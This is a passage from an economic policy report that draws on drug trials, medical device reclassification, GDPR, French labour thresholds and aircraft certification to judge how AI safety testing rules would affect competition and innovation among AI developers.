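Mulcahy and colleagues provide more direct evidence of economies of scale. They estimated how much a company's research spending rises with each additional patient-month (one patient in a trial for one month). The increase averaged $6,176 at the 20 largest companies, 27.4 percent less than the $8,501 at the others. For the smallest fifth of companies, it was $11,405.

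Another 10,000 patient-months of trials would therefore cost about $62 million at a top-20 company, $85 million at a typical smaller one and $114 million at one of the smallest. Large companies can presumably reuse trial sites, staff and contracts that a small company has to arrange from scratch.

Part of the difference may not reflect efficiency, because the calculation includes all research spending. A young company that spends most of its money in the laboratory and has few patients in trials can appear to have a high cost per patient-month even if it runs its trials as cheaply as Pfizer. Mulcahy and colleagues acknowledge that large firms may do a different mix of research. So the 27.4 percent is better read as an upper limit on large firms' advantage in running trials.

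They also found that a firm's fixed cost of research was less than $500,000 a year. Most spending rises with the number of patients, so a small company with one modest trial doesn't have to pay for a large research organisation first. For a single drug, though, the trials are still a fixed and sunk cost.

### How small biotechnology firms survive

Although testing is expensive and large firms do it more cheaply, small and medium companies accounted for 64 percent of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2018, according to figures that Sertkaya and colleagues cite. They survive largely because a company can now enter the drug business without doing every part of it.

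Investors can limit their risk because testing is split into three phases. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, a new company needs about $19 million to take one drug through laboratory work and phase 1, and another $21 million for phase 2. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies, can pay for one step at a time and stop if the results are bad. The $89 million for phase 3 is needed only after the earlier phases have eliminated most failures.

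By then the small company may have found a partner. Carpenter and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which one firm discovers a compound and licenses it to another, which pays an upfront fee and further sums when the drug reaches agreed milestones. A third firm may sell the drug. The small company can also sell itself outright. The buyer can run trials more cheaply and has a history with the FDA, advantages the small firm lacks.

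The 20 largest spenders account for about three-quarters of research spending in Mulcahy and colleagues' sample of listed companies. That sample leaves out private companies, which do a growing share of early research. In a broader count reported by R&D World, the top 20 companies account for half of research spending.

American law also gives small firms some help, though it doesn't excuse them from proving that their drugs work. Since 1992, drug companies have paid user fees that help fund FDA reviews. A company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee waived on its first application. The saving is minor, since Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the whole application and review stage costs $2.6 million per drug.

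The maker of an orphan drug, one for a rare disease, gets a tax credit for its trials and seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve a competitor's version of the same drug for that disease. The trials are often smaller, and the FDA may accept a single pivotal trial when there are too few patients for a second. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had orphan status or another special designation, or used a faster pathway.

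The success of biotechnology is compatible with Thomas's findings. The small firms he studied faced the 1962 rule before orphan drug incentives existed and before venture capital became a major source of money for drug research. Many of today's small firms also enter as suppliers to the large companies rather than as rivals. Even when testing is costly, many new inventors can enter the industry while the same few companies continue to dominate sales.

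### What carries over to AI

The most important difference between drug testing and AI safety evaluation is the size of the burden. Human trials make up about half of the full cost of a drug. In the 2026 estimate given earlier, a complete programme of safety evaluation costs 1.2 percent of development spending for a well-funded AI newcomer and 0.11 percent for a leading laboratory. A rule that doubled the cost of a new drug severely harmed small firms, but that is a poor guide to the effects of a rule that adds about 1 percent. The comparison would be closer for a small company adapting an existing model, if it ever had to run the same tests.

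A drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas none of the four main frontier AI laws requires premarket approval. If governments required such approval for AI, Carpenter and colleagues' findings would become much more relevant. Testing bodies already know the largest developers well from years of voluntary cooperation, and they might clear those companies' models faster without intending to favour them. Decision deadlines and early meetings with new developers could reduce that advantage.

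AI start-ups would find it harder to follow the biotechnology route. A compound doesn't change when a large company buys it, so the buyer can rely on the earlier trials. A developer that buys a small firm's model will probably retrain it or combine it with its own, and the resulting model will need new tests. Seven years of exclusivity would also have little value for a model that better ones replace within months.

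Drug companies and AI developers also spend money in a different order. A drug company pays for its cheapest human tests first and its most expensive one last, so it learns about most failures before spending most of the money. An AI developer pays for training before it can fully test the model. Evaluating the model at intervals during training would give investors some early warning, but a dangerous capability that appears only near the end would still put nearly the whole investment at risk.

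Drug law holds small companies to the same basic standard of proof as large ones and helps them pay to meet it, which protects patients whoever makes the drug. The American AI laws instead exempt smaller developers from the main duties. Governments could apply the drug-law approach to AI by paying for small developers' tests.

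## Medical devices: what happened when approval rules were relaxed

The 1962 drug law made testing harder, whereas the FDA has relaxed the approval rules for some medical devices, such as soft contact lenses and hospital beds. Because similar devices stayed under the old rules, economists can compare the two groups to see how easier approval affects competition and safety.

### Three routes to market

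Congress put medical devices under FDA supervision in 1976. The agency sorts them into three classes by risk.

| Class | Example | What the maker must usually do | Average reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Tongue depressors | Register its factory | A small fee |
| II, moderate risk | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million |
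| III, high risk | Heart stents | Win premarket approval with clinical evidence | $75 million |

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 companies for the two large figures. Most of the companies were at an early stage and estimated their own FDA-related spending, so an experienced manufacturer may well spend less. The $75 million is about 80 percent of the $94 million total cost of bringing a Class III device from concept to approval. By these estimates, moving a device from Class III to Class II saves about $51 million, more than half of that total.

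### How Rogers compared the devices

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, used difference-in-differences, the same method used to compare American and British drug research. He began with every change of class from 1980 to 2015. For moves from Class III to II, he kept the 12 device types that the FDA reclassified on its own initiative, including digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. He excluded moves that manufacturers had petitioned for, because a company may ask for easier rules just when it has a product ready. For moves from Class II to I, he used about 120 device types that the FDA reclassified in 1996 and 1998, based largely on past deaths and injuries.

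He then chose three sets of comparison devices for each change. One set had similar numbers of patents, new products or injuries in the previous five years. Another treated similar ailments. The third contained devices that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. For example, extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III, are a natural comparison for daily-wear lenses.

Suppose companies submitted one new contact lens a year before the change and five a year afterwards, while submissions of the comparison devices rose from one to two a year. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 1 = 3 extra submissions a year. Rogers repeats this calculation for every change of class and averages the results. Each change has its own comparison group, which excludes devices that have already changed class. If those devices were included, continuing growth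 in their submissions would make the later change look weaker than it was.

The comparison would be misleading if the FDA had picked devices in which innovation was about to increase anyway. Rogers found no sign of this in the decade before the changes, when innovation in the reclassified and comparison devices followed similar trends. The timing of the changes also seems to have had little to do with new technology. The contact lens decision, for example, took about ten years, partly because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications.

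The table gives his preferred estimates, which use the first comparison group. All figures are yearly averages for one device type.

| | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | No data | No data |
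| New firms submitting a device | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Experienced firms entering from other device types | 0.28 | +1.38 | No data | No data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |

### From strict to moderate rules

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140 percent and submissions of new devices by about 315 percent. Later patents cited the new patents more often, and investors valued them more highly, so companies were not just filing trivial variations. Prices of procedures that use the devices didn't clearly change, though Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to price data.

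Entry by new firms rose by 600 percent, but only from one new firm every 14 years to one every two years for a typical device type. Among the additional entrants, firms that already sold other kinds of device outnumbered new firms by more than three to one. The strict rules had therefore protected the makers of each device from established companies as well as from start-ups.

Submissions still rose most, in percentage terms, among inexperienced firms. Among companies that had dealt with the FDA before, they rose by roughly 850 percent in the least experienced quarter and 50 percent in the most experienced. Few of the newcomers seem to have been owned by large companies. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

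The safety results are less reassuring than Rogers's summary that severe adverse events "do not increase". The combined count of serious events rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Reported hospitalisations did rise significantly, both in his preferred estimate and, in an alternative calculation, against all three comparison groups. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Rogers put an earlier version of the result under the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety".

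Part of the increase is probably due to wider use, since more devices on the market should mean more patients with devices that can fail. Only three device types were linked to procedures, so Rogers could not calculate injuries per use. In his cost-benefit estimate, he weighs about one additional death a year per device type, which he values at $10 million, against $32 million in new inventions. The ranges overlap, since costs could be as high as $24 million and benefits as low as $20.5 million.

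In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler questioned the estimate of benefits in an earlier version of the paper. He asked whether 20 percent of the new patents' market value should count as a gain to society, and what had happened to the cost of the research. He accepted that changes of class can have big effects on entry and patenting, but doubted that the Class III results would apply to other devices. The FDA had relaxed the rules for the Class III devices studied because it considered them safer than the rest of their class.

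Rogers's earlier drafts also reported larger effects on entry. In the November 2023 draft, new entry rose tenfold after a move from Class III to II, compared with 600 percent in the current version, and by 200 percent after a move from Class II to I, compared with 72 percent. In the July 2023 draft, which used claims from a single university hospital system, procedure prices fell by 40 percent after moves from Class III to II. That fall disappeared in the later versions, which use national data. The direction of the entry effect has stayed the same across drafts, but its size is uncertain, as expected with 12 device types.

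Even an exact figure would have little bearing on frontier AI, because the change of class removed more than half the cost of bringing a device to market, while a well-funded AI newcomer would save only about 1 percent by dropping its safety evaluations. Fiedler's point about selection also applies, since a government that relaxed AI testing would presumably start with the models it considered least dangerous. Good results for those models would not justify exempting the most capable ones.

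### From moderate to minimal rules

Class I devices usually need no FDA submission, so Rogers could only use patents to measure entry after devices moved from Class II to Class I. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent. This result is weaker than the one for Class III, since it loses statistical significance in two of his three alternative calculations. The number of established firms entering didn't rise significantly.

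Rogers reports that procedure prices fell by 32 percent, but this is a change in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 27 percent. The estimate covers 15 device types that he linked to medical procedures with the help of an AI model. When professional medical coders made the links instead, the fall was about 13 percent. Lower prices are more plausible for generic products such as hospital beds, where new sellers compete mainly on price, than for new kinds of spinal implant, whose sellers can charge more because their products are different.

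The most surprising result is that reports of serious harm from the deregulated devices fell relative to those from comparison devices after the FDA stopped its reviews. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than he would otherwise have expected. The table shows an estimated fall of 1.77 a year from a starting level of 0.14. A count can't fall below zero, so an estimate this large is possible only because reports about the comparison devices rose sharply while those about the deregulated devices did not.

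Fiedler suspected that a change in the data had affected the results. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, when many of the devices were reclassified. If manufacturers of the comparison devices had more old problems to report, the new data would make deregulation look safer than it was. The low counts before 1996 also make it hard to tell whether the two groups had been following similar trends.

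Rogers answers that reports from hospitals and other sources also fell, even though their coverage didn't change in the same way. Product recalls fell by about half relative to the comparison devices, starting about seven years after the change. These checks make a large deterioration in safety unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of an improvement because recall data begin only in 2000, too late to compare the devices before the change.

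Evidence from devices such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing is a better guide to small, specialised AI tools with familiar risks than to frontier models, which have little in common with these devices. Even a modest testing programme can take up a large share of the budget for such a tool. For these tools, the device evidence suggests that removing a prior review can bring in competitors and lower prices without obvious harm.

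### Lawsuits in place of tests

Rogers's first explanation for the safety gains is legal liability, a maker's duty to pay people its product injures. In the early 1990s, American courts often blocked injury claims against makers of Class II devices because the FDA had cleared the devices. When a device moved to Class I, its maker no longer needed clearance but lost this defence, so it could reduce its expected legal bills by making the device safer.

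Liability gives companies with few assets less reason to make their products safer. Suppose a device has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and a $300,000 improvement would halve that chance. A company with $500 million in assets would reduce its expected damages from $1 million to $500,000, so the improvement pays for itself. A company with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million before it goes bankrupt. Its expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $25,000, so the improvement would cost its owners more than it saved them.

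The data fit this pattern. After deregulation, the largest firms became much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less and had smaller reductions in serious events. Rogers also studied more than 200 device types that moved from Class II to Class I in 2015, when most of their makers could already be sued. New firms entered, but safety did not change noticeably.

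However, the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection for Class II devices in general in 1996, so devices that the FDA released in 1998 had already lost much of that protection, as had some devices in the comparison groups. Liability may still explain part of the improvement, but deregulation was not the only reason that makers faced more lawsuits.

Liability has a more serious limit as a substitute for testing AI models. A start-up with $20 million in sales could not pay for a catastrophe on the scale that California's law describes, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt even a leading laboratory. The victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model helped the attacker, whereas an injured patient usually knows which implant failed. If a developer can already be sued whether or not it tests, dropping the tests adds no new liability, and the 2015 case is the closer precedent.

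Rogers suggests requiring companies below a certain size to carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless firms more or insist on precautions, much as a regulator would. But AI insurers would have few past claims to base prices on and would probably ask for safety evaluations themselves, so companies would still have to pay for testing, only at the request of an insurer instead of a government.

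### How well people understand the technology

The second explanation is the maturity of the device type. When a type is new, neither makers nor regulators know all the ways it can fail, and testing before sale finds some of them. After decades of use, engineers can write the known failures into technical standards, and another trial reveals less.

Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission and compared its age with the change in safety after the rules were relaxed, measured by the share of reported problems that were serious. For moves from Class III to II, the estimated change in that share was about 5 percentage points lower for each additional ten years of age, reaching zero at around 30 years. By this estimate, relaxing the rules for a ten-year-old device would raise the serious share by about 10 points. For moves from Class II to I, the estimated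 change reaches zero at 63 years.

These cutoffs are much less precise than they sound. The first comes from only 25 device types, including some that manufacturers had petitioned to move, and the slope behind the second is barely distinguishable from zero. Rogers calculates that more than 80 percent of current Class III device types are over 30 years old. But some old devices remain in Class III because a failure can kill, even if engineers understand it well.

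General-purpose AI models are young by any such measure, and each generation can fail in ways that the last one didn't. Rogers's evidence supports testing before release at this stage. But relaxing the rules for devices increased patenting most at the same stage, so testing AI models before release is likely to reduce innovation most while they are young.

Calendar age is probably the wrong measure for AI, because a new model with abilities well below the frontier may pose only risks that people have studied in earlier models. The EU's Code of Practice makes an exception for models similar to one considered safe, much like the Class II route for devices. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine judged that the device route was insufficient to assure safety. When each product differs slightly from the last, later ones can be very different from the one that somebody tested thoroughly.

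### What tests teach buyers

The number of new firms doesn't measure what buyers learn from a test. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured this for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, both the United States and the European Union required evidence of safety, but only the FDA also required makers to show that a stent was effective, usually through a large randomised trial.

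| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of manufacturers in the market | 4 | 21 |
| Average number of stents on sale | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of trial patients, where published | 1,313 | 280 |

European doctors also got new stents earlier. The stents that eventually reached America arrived there an average of ten months later than in Europe. Judged only by the number of competitors and products, the European rules look far better.

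Grennan and Town then compared European hospitals' use of stents that were undergoing American trials with their use of stents that were not. Doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups when they first went on sale. As the American trials progressed, use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier, which suggests that doctors were learning which ones worked. Use of the other stents showed neither change. Ordinary use taught doctors almost nothing, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

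They used prices and purchases at nearly 800 hospitals to estimate how much this information was worth, then weighed that value against the cost and delay of trials. The combined benefit to buyers and sellers in Europe would have been 3 to 7 percent higher with trials at least 16 months longer. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in their model. Europe also benefited from testing that the United States required and Europe did not, and it would have lost 6.4 percent if the FDA had lowered its requirements to the European level.

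So the market with a fifth as many manufacturers had the better testing rule. This shows that a testing rule can reduce the number of competitors and still leave buyers better off. The finding doesn't contradict Rogers, who studied devices the FDA had singled out as suitable for easier rules. Grennan and Town did not study how trial requirements affect earlier research, where some of the harm to innovation might occur, and they could not estimate the value of the safety tests that both regions required.

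AI evaluations would bring the same benefit only if they were public and understandable. Heart specialists follow trial results closely and choose stents accordingly. A business that buys an AI model may learn from a published test of its reliability, but developers have good reason to withhold details of how a model helped with a weapon. Long trials are also less suitable for products that companies replace within months. In Grennan and Town's model, the best trial is longer when existing products are good, because patients lose less by waiting, and shorter when testing is expensive.

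They also calculated that if doctors could learn as much from careful monitoring after a stent goes on sale as from a trial, at no extra cost, the benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent, because good stents could reach patients sooner. The incident reports in the new AI laws are a limited step in this direction, since they record critical failures but not how often a model works properly. Monitoring after release also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe that a single use could cause.

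### Being first, and the value of guidelines

Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014 conference paper, final version 2017) found that the first company to enter the market with a new kind of medical device waited longer for FDA approval than those that followed, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. The extra wait used up 16 to 21 percent of the time the first company could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

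Small firms seem to respond by letting others enter the market first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among followers, presumably because the wait is harder for them to finance.

The delay might occur because new technology is harder to judge, or because reviewers have not yet decided what evidence to request. Stern's results favour the second explanation. Technical novelty made little difference, but approval times fell by about 40 percent after the FDA published formal guidance for a type of device. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes such reductions for stents, heart valves and catheters for treating irregular heartbeats. Such guidance tells companies what standard of proof they must meet without lowering it.

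In frontier AI, the largest developers are usually the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, so they bear most of the cost of working out how to test for it. Smaller companies can follow more cheaply if the methods become public. The saving could be large, since the choice of token limit alone changed the cost twentyfold in the earlier cybersecurity example. A regulator could remove that variation by publishing an accepted limit, which would matter far more to a small developer than to Google.

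But a bad guideline could be worse than none. A rule that accepted the lower limit in that example would have made tests cheap, but they would have missed much of what the models could do. A limit for AI agents may also need revision with each new generation of models, whereas FDA guidance on stents can remain useful for years.

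## Privacy and labour law: rules for all firms and rules that spare small ones

Medicine offers little evidence about how rules that depend on a firm's size, such as the American AI laws, affect competition, but privacy and labour law offer more. The European Union's 2018 privacy law covers one-person app makers as well as Google, while a set of French labour rules applies only to firms with at least 50 employees.

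### A privacy law for every firm

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave firms until May 25, 2018 to comply. Firms must limit the personal data they handle, audit how they use it, and let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. Foreign firms that target people in Europe must also comply.

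Websites depend on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor as the page loads, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from a visitor in France.

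One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration rose by 17 percent, from 0.0146 to 0.0171, as if a market of 68 equal vendors had shrunk to 58. In advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most, the index rose by 25 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook also lost customers, but their share of the shrinking market grew.

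The vendors' own compliance costs can't easily explain such a quick change. Websites chose the vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they saw large vendors as better products or as less of a legal risk. The same could happen in AI. A European company worried about the AI Act might choose a model from Google or OpenAI because it assumes that they have done the required tests. Exempting small developers from testing would not remove their disadvantage, and might make it worse. A recognised test result that they could show customers would help more, as in Leland's model of licensing.

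By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels. Advertising was the only large category that was still clearly more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could resume using their vendors. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of what a strictly enforced rule would do.

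Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, and vendor use had been growing before the deadline, so their one-week results are the most reliable. They also had no price data, so they could not tell whether the largest vendors used their stronger position to charge more. *Reciprocal interplay between personal data protection under the GDPR and market concentration* (Yang, 2025) found that the law reduced concentration in social media, so not every market became more concentrated.

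The way the EU calculates fines seems to have mattered too. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the maximum fine depending on worldwide revenue, so that a site with few European visitors risks as much as any other but has less to gain from serving them. Fines under the AI Act also depend on worldwide revenue, so a developer with few European customers might keep a new model out of Europe rather than test it to European standards.

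### The missing apps

The largest estimate of harm from the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

The apps that left had only about 3.3 percent of total usage, so few people would have missed them. The apps that developers never launched probably mattered more. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a higher cost deters some that would have succeeded as well as those that would have failed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of all new apps. Using a model of consumer demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the smaller choice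 of apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third.

In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced new technical requirements and later removed apps whose makers had not updated them. Apple's store, where such removals were already routine, had no similar drop in 2018.

Some of Janßen and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the GDPR affected developers worldwide or something else was removing apps everywhere. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates, which could mean that their makers had decided not to pay for compliance or that Google was clearing out old software. The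 one-third figure is therefore weak evidence of the GDPR's effect.

The fall in new apps is more convincing evidence of the law's effect, because it was about as large in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. But the number of new apps had begun to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was maturing. In 2020, the Play Store was still gaining only about 60,000 apps a quarter, down from about 200,000 before the decline.

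A privacy audit can cost more than a simple app earns, so these results apply better to small firms that adapt existing AI models than to frontier developers.

### What the privacy studies don't measure

Researchers can count apps and vendors much more easily than they can value privacy. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps requesting access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 to 44 percent, though part of the decline continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of consumer losses leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice.

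*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes stronger evidence from Microsoft's cloud service. In the second year of the GDPR, the amount of data European firms stored there fell by 26 percent relative to American firms. The benefit to the people whose data it was is harder to judge. In one survey, Polish students valued their new rights at about €6.50 a month, while surveys of Norwegian students found no increase in their sense of control over their data.

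Johnson also reports that the number of investments in European technology start-ups fell by 26 percent relative to a comparison group, with young companies among the worst affected. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* and concluded that the law had modestly improved privacy at a cost that fell disproportionately on smaller firms. Studies of AI rules will face the same imbalance in evidence, because researchers can count the developers that leave the market but not the attacks that a test prevented.

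### A line at 50 employees

Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Economists have found an unusual cluster of firms just below this threshold.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the size threshold also affects firms' willingness to innovate. In their model, a firm grows by adding products, and the rules act as a tax on all of its profit once it crosses the threshold. They estimate the tax at 2.6 percent.

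Suppose each product earns €100,000 a year, and a firm reaches 50 employees with its fifteenth product. The table compares three firms, each considering one more product.

| | 5 products | 14 products | 20 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit now, after the cost of the rules | €500,000 | €1,400,000 | €1,948,000 |
| Profit with one more product | €600,000 | €1,461,000 | €2,045,400 |
| Gain | €100,000 | €61,000 | €97,400 |

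The middle firm earns €100,000 from its new product but must pay 2.6 percent of its entire €1.5 million profit, or €39,000, which leaves €61,000. If the product costs €75,000 to develop, the small and large firms will both go ahead, but the middle firm, which is at the threshold, will not.

In general, if π is the profit on each product, τ is the tax rate and n is the number of products that takes a firm over the line, the gain from crossing is

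π(1 − τn).

For a firm that is already over the line, the gain from another product is π(1 − τ). A firm that crosses the line gains much less, because it must start paying the tax on all n products. In Aghion and colleagues' illustrative version of the model, a firm's rate of innovation per product varies with the square of the gain from another product. The firm at the line would therefore innovate about 63 percent less than it would without the rules, and the large firm about 5 percent less.

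French data show the same pattern. Among 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with one dipped just below 50 employees. Firms near that size might have differed in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when demand grew in the foreign markets that firms already sold to. Firms usually responded by patenting more, but the response was much weaker among those just below 50 employees.

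They estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.8 percent, enough to lower yearly economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. This figure comes from a model that counts the cost of the rules but not the benefits to employees. Most of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less once they reach a certain size. Some of the loss would remain even if small firms were not exempt, because larger firms would still have to follow the rules.

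The harm was confined to minor inventions. A firm with a major invention expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so the cost of passing that threshold hardly matters to it.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that the French rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In an earlier version of the study, the exemption mainly benefited small firms, partly at the expense of workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms. The loss to the economy was under 1 percent of GDP if wages could adjust, but more than 5 percent if they could not fall.

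### Would AI companies stop at $500 million?

The American AI laws set a similar threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue. The full testing programme described earlier, which is more than these laws require, would cost a newcomer $3.6 million a year. If the company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, another $7.2 million in sales would cover that cost. Only a company whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $507.2 million would gain by keeping its sales below the threshold.

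A company that grows by 5 percent a year has about a 29 percent chance of landing in that range as it passes the line, compared with about 2 percent for a company that doubles its revenue every year. Successful AI companies can grow very quickly, and Anthropic now takes in $500 million in less than three days, so a cluster like the French one is unlikely at this revenue line. A more expensive rule could still produce one. If crossing the line cost $50 million a year, the range would extend to $600 million, and a company that doubled its revenue every year would have a 26 percent chance of landing in it.

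Companies are more likely to change when or how they record their sales. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company could delay a large contract from December to January and postpone its duties by a year without losing the sale. Splitting into subsidiaries wouldn't work, because affiliates' revenue counts. But a small laboratory that licenses its model to a large company would not have to count that company's revenue, as long as the company doesn't control the laboratory.

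Fast growth also limits how long the exemption lasts, but not enough to make it harmless. A company with $60 million in revenue that doubles every year would reach the threshold in just over three years, and in that time it could release several frontier models without having to meet the main duties. A dangerous AI model can also harm people with no connection to its developer, whereas the lack of a safety committee at a small French firm mostly puts the firm's own workers at risk.

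Clustering is more likely at a compute threshold, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. A developer planning a run 10 percent above the threshold could shrink it slightly and lose little quality, but one that needs five times the threshold to match its rivals would give up much more. Researchers may struggle to detect clustering because there are so few models to study. CSIS counted only about 18 above the European threshold, while the French studies had data on many thousands of firms.

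Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by phasing in the duties as firms grow. In the French example, suppose the tax began at 0.26 percent with the fifteenth product and rose by the same amount with each further product, reaching 2.6 percent at the twenty-fourth. Every new product would then add at least €91,000 in profit, so no firm would reject one that cost €75,000 to develop. An AI law could similarly require cheap automated tests from developers with $50 million in revenue and add expert red teaming as they grow. Small developers would pay more than under a full exemption, but fewer of their models would go untested.

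## Aircraft certification: costs, new manufacturers and safety

Aviation law sets requirements by type of aircraft, whereas French labour law and the American AI laws exempt small companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies light rules to a two-seat recreational plane and its strictest rules to an airliner, whoever builds them. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) calls this principle the "safety continuum", under which certification is more rigorous for kinds of aircraft that expose the public to more risk. Manufacturers need premarket approval for all aircraft above the lightest classes, as drug companies do for new drugs.

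### How a design earns a type certificate

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes how the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, certify airliner designs. The process usually takes several years. It begins when the manufacturer presents the design, a schedule and a list of the rules it thinks should apply, and the authority appoints a team.

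The two sides then agree on the requirements that this design must meet, known as the certification basis. If the design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the authority writes a "special condition" for it. They also agree on the means of compliance, which are the detailed technical standards that will satisfy each requirement, and on the evidence the manufacturer will produce, such as calculations, laboratory tests or flights. The manufacturer carries out this plan with a prototype. The authority examines the results, looking most closely at the parts most critical to safety, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied.

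Before starting regular production, the company must also get a production certificate by showing that its factory can build the approved design repeatedly to the same quality. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate, according to the National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*.

A single requirement can take years to satisfy. Cirrus, a Minnesota company that began with home-built kits, made its planes from composite materials, which conduct electricity badly and can blow apart when lightning strikes. According to *The Road Less Traveled*, a 2003 article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the company laid strips of aluminium mesh along the important areas and tested 150 parts over two years. The FAA approved the test plan beforehand, and it or its representative watched the tests. Cirrus also spent about $10 million on a parachute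 that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground, which no existing rule covered.

An aircraft's most critical systems are meant to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone can't establish that. If a prototype flew 3,000 hours without a failure, the manufacturer could be 95 percent confident only that failures were rarer than about one in 1,000 hours. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. AI evaluators have no comparable method, because nobody can yet divide a model into parts with known failure rates. They have to test the whole model and may miss behaviour that rarely appears.

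### What certification costs

The most quoted comparison of certification costs by aircraft class comes from *The cost of certification* by the aviation writer Johnson (2012), who warned that his figures were "just discussion". Estimates for jets come from people in the industry.

| Aircraft | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sport aircraft | $125,000 to $150,000 | Showing compliance after design and testing |
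| Primary category, a simplified class for small personal aircraft | About $1 million | Certification |
| Conventional small aircraft | About $25 million | Certification, taken as half of a $50 million total |
| Small business jet | $500 million | Certification, as of 2003 |
| New business jet | $800 million to more than $1.5 billion | The whole programme, as of 2019 |

More recent figures are hardly more precise. AOPA's *Redefining light sport*, published in 2026, puts certification of a conventional small aircraft at "tens of millions of dollars" and many years, which is consistent with Johnson's $25 million. The $800 million is an estimate by a former executive at several jet makers, quoted in Corporate Jet Investor's *How competitive is business jet manufacturing?*

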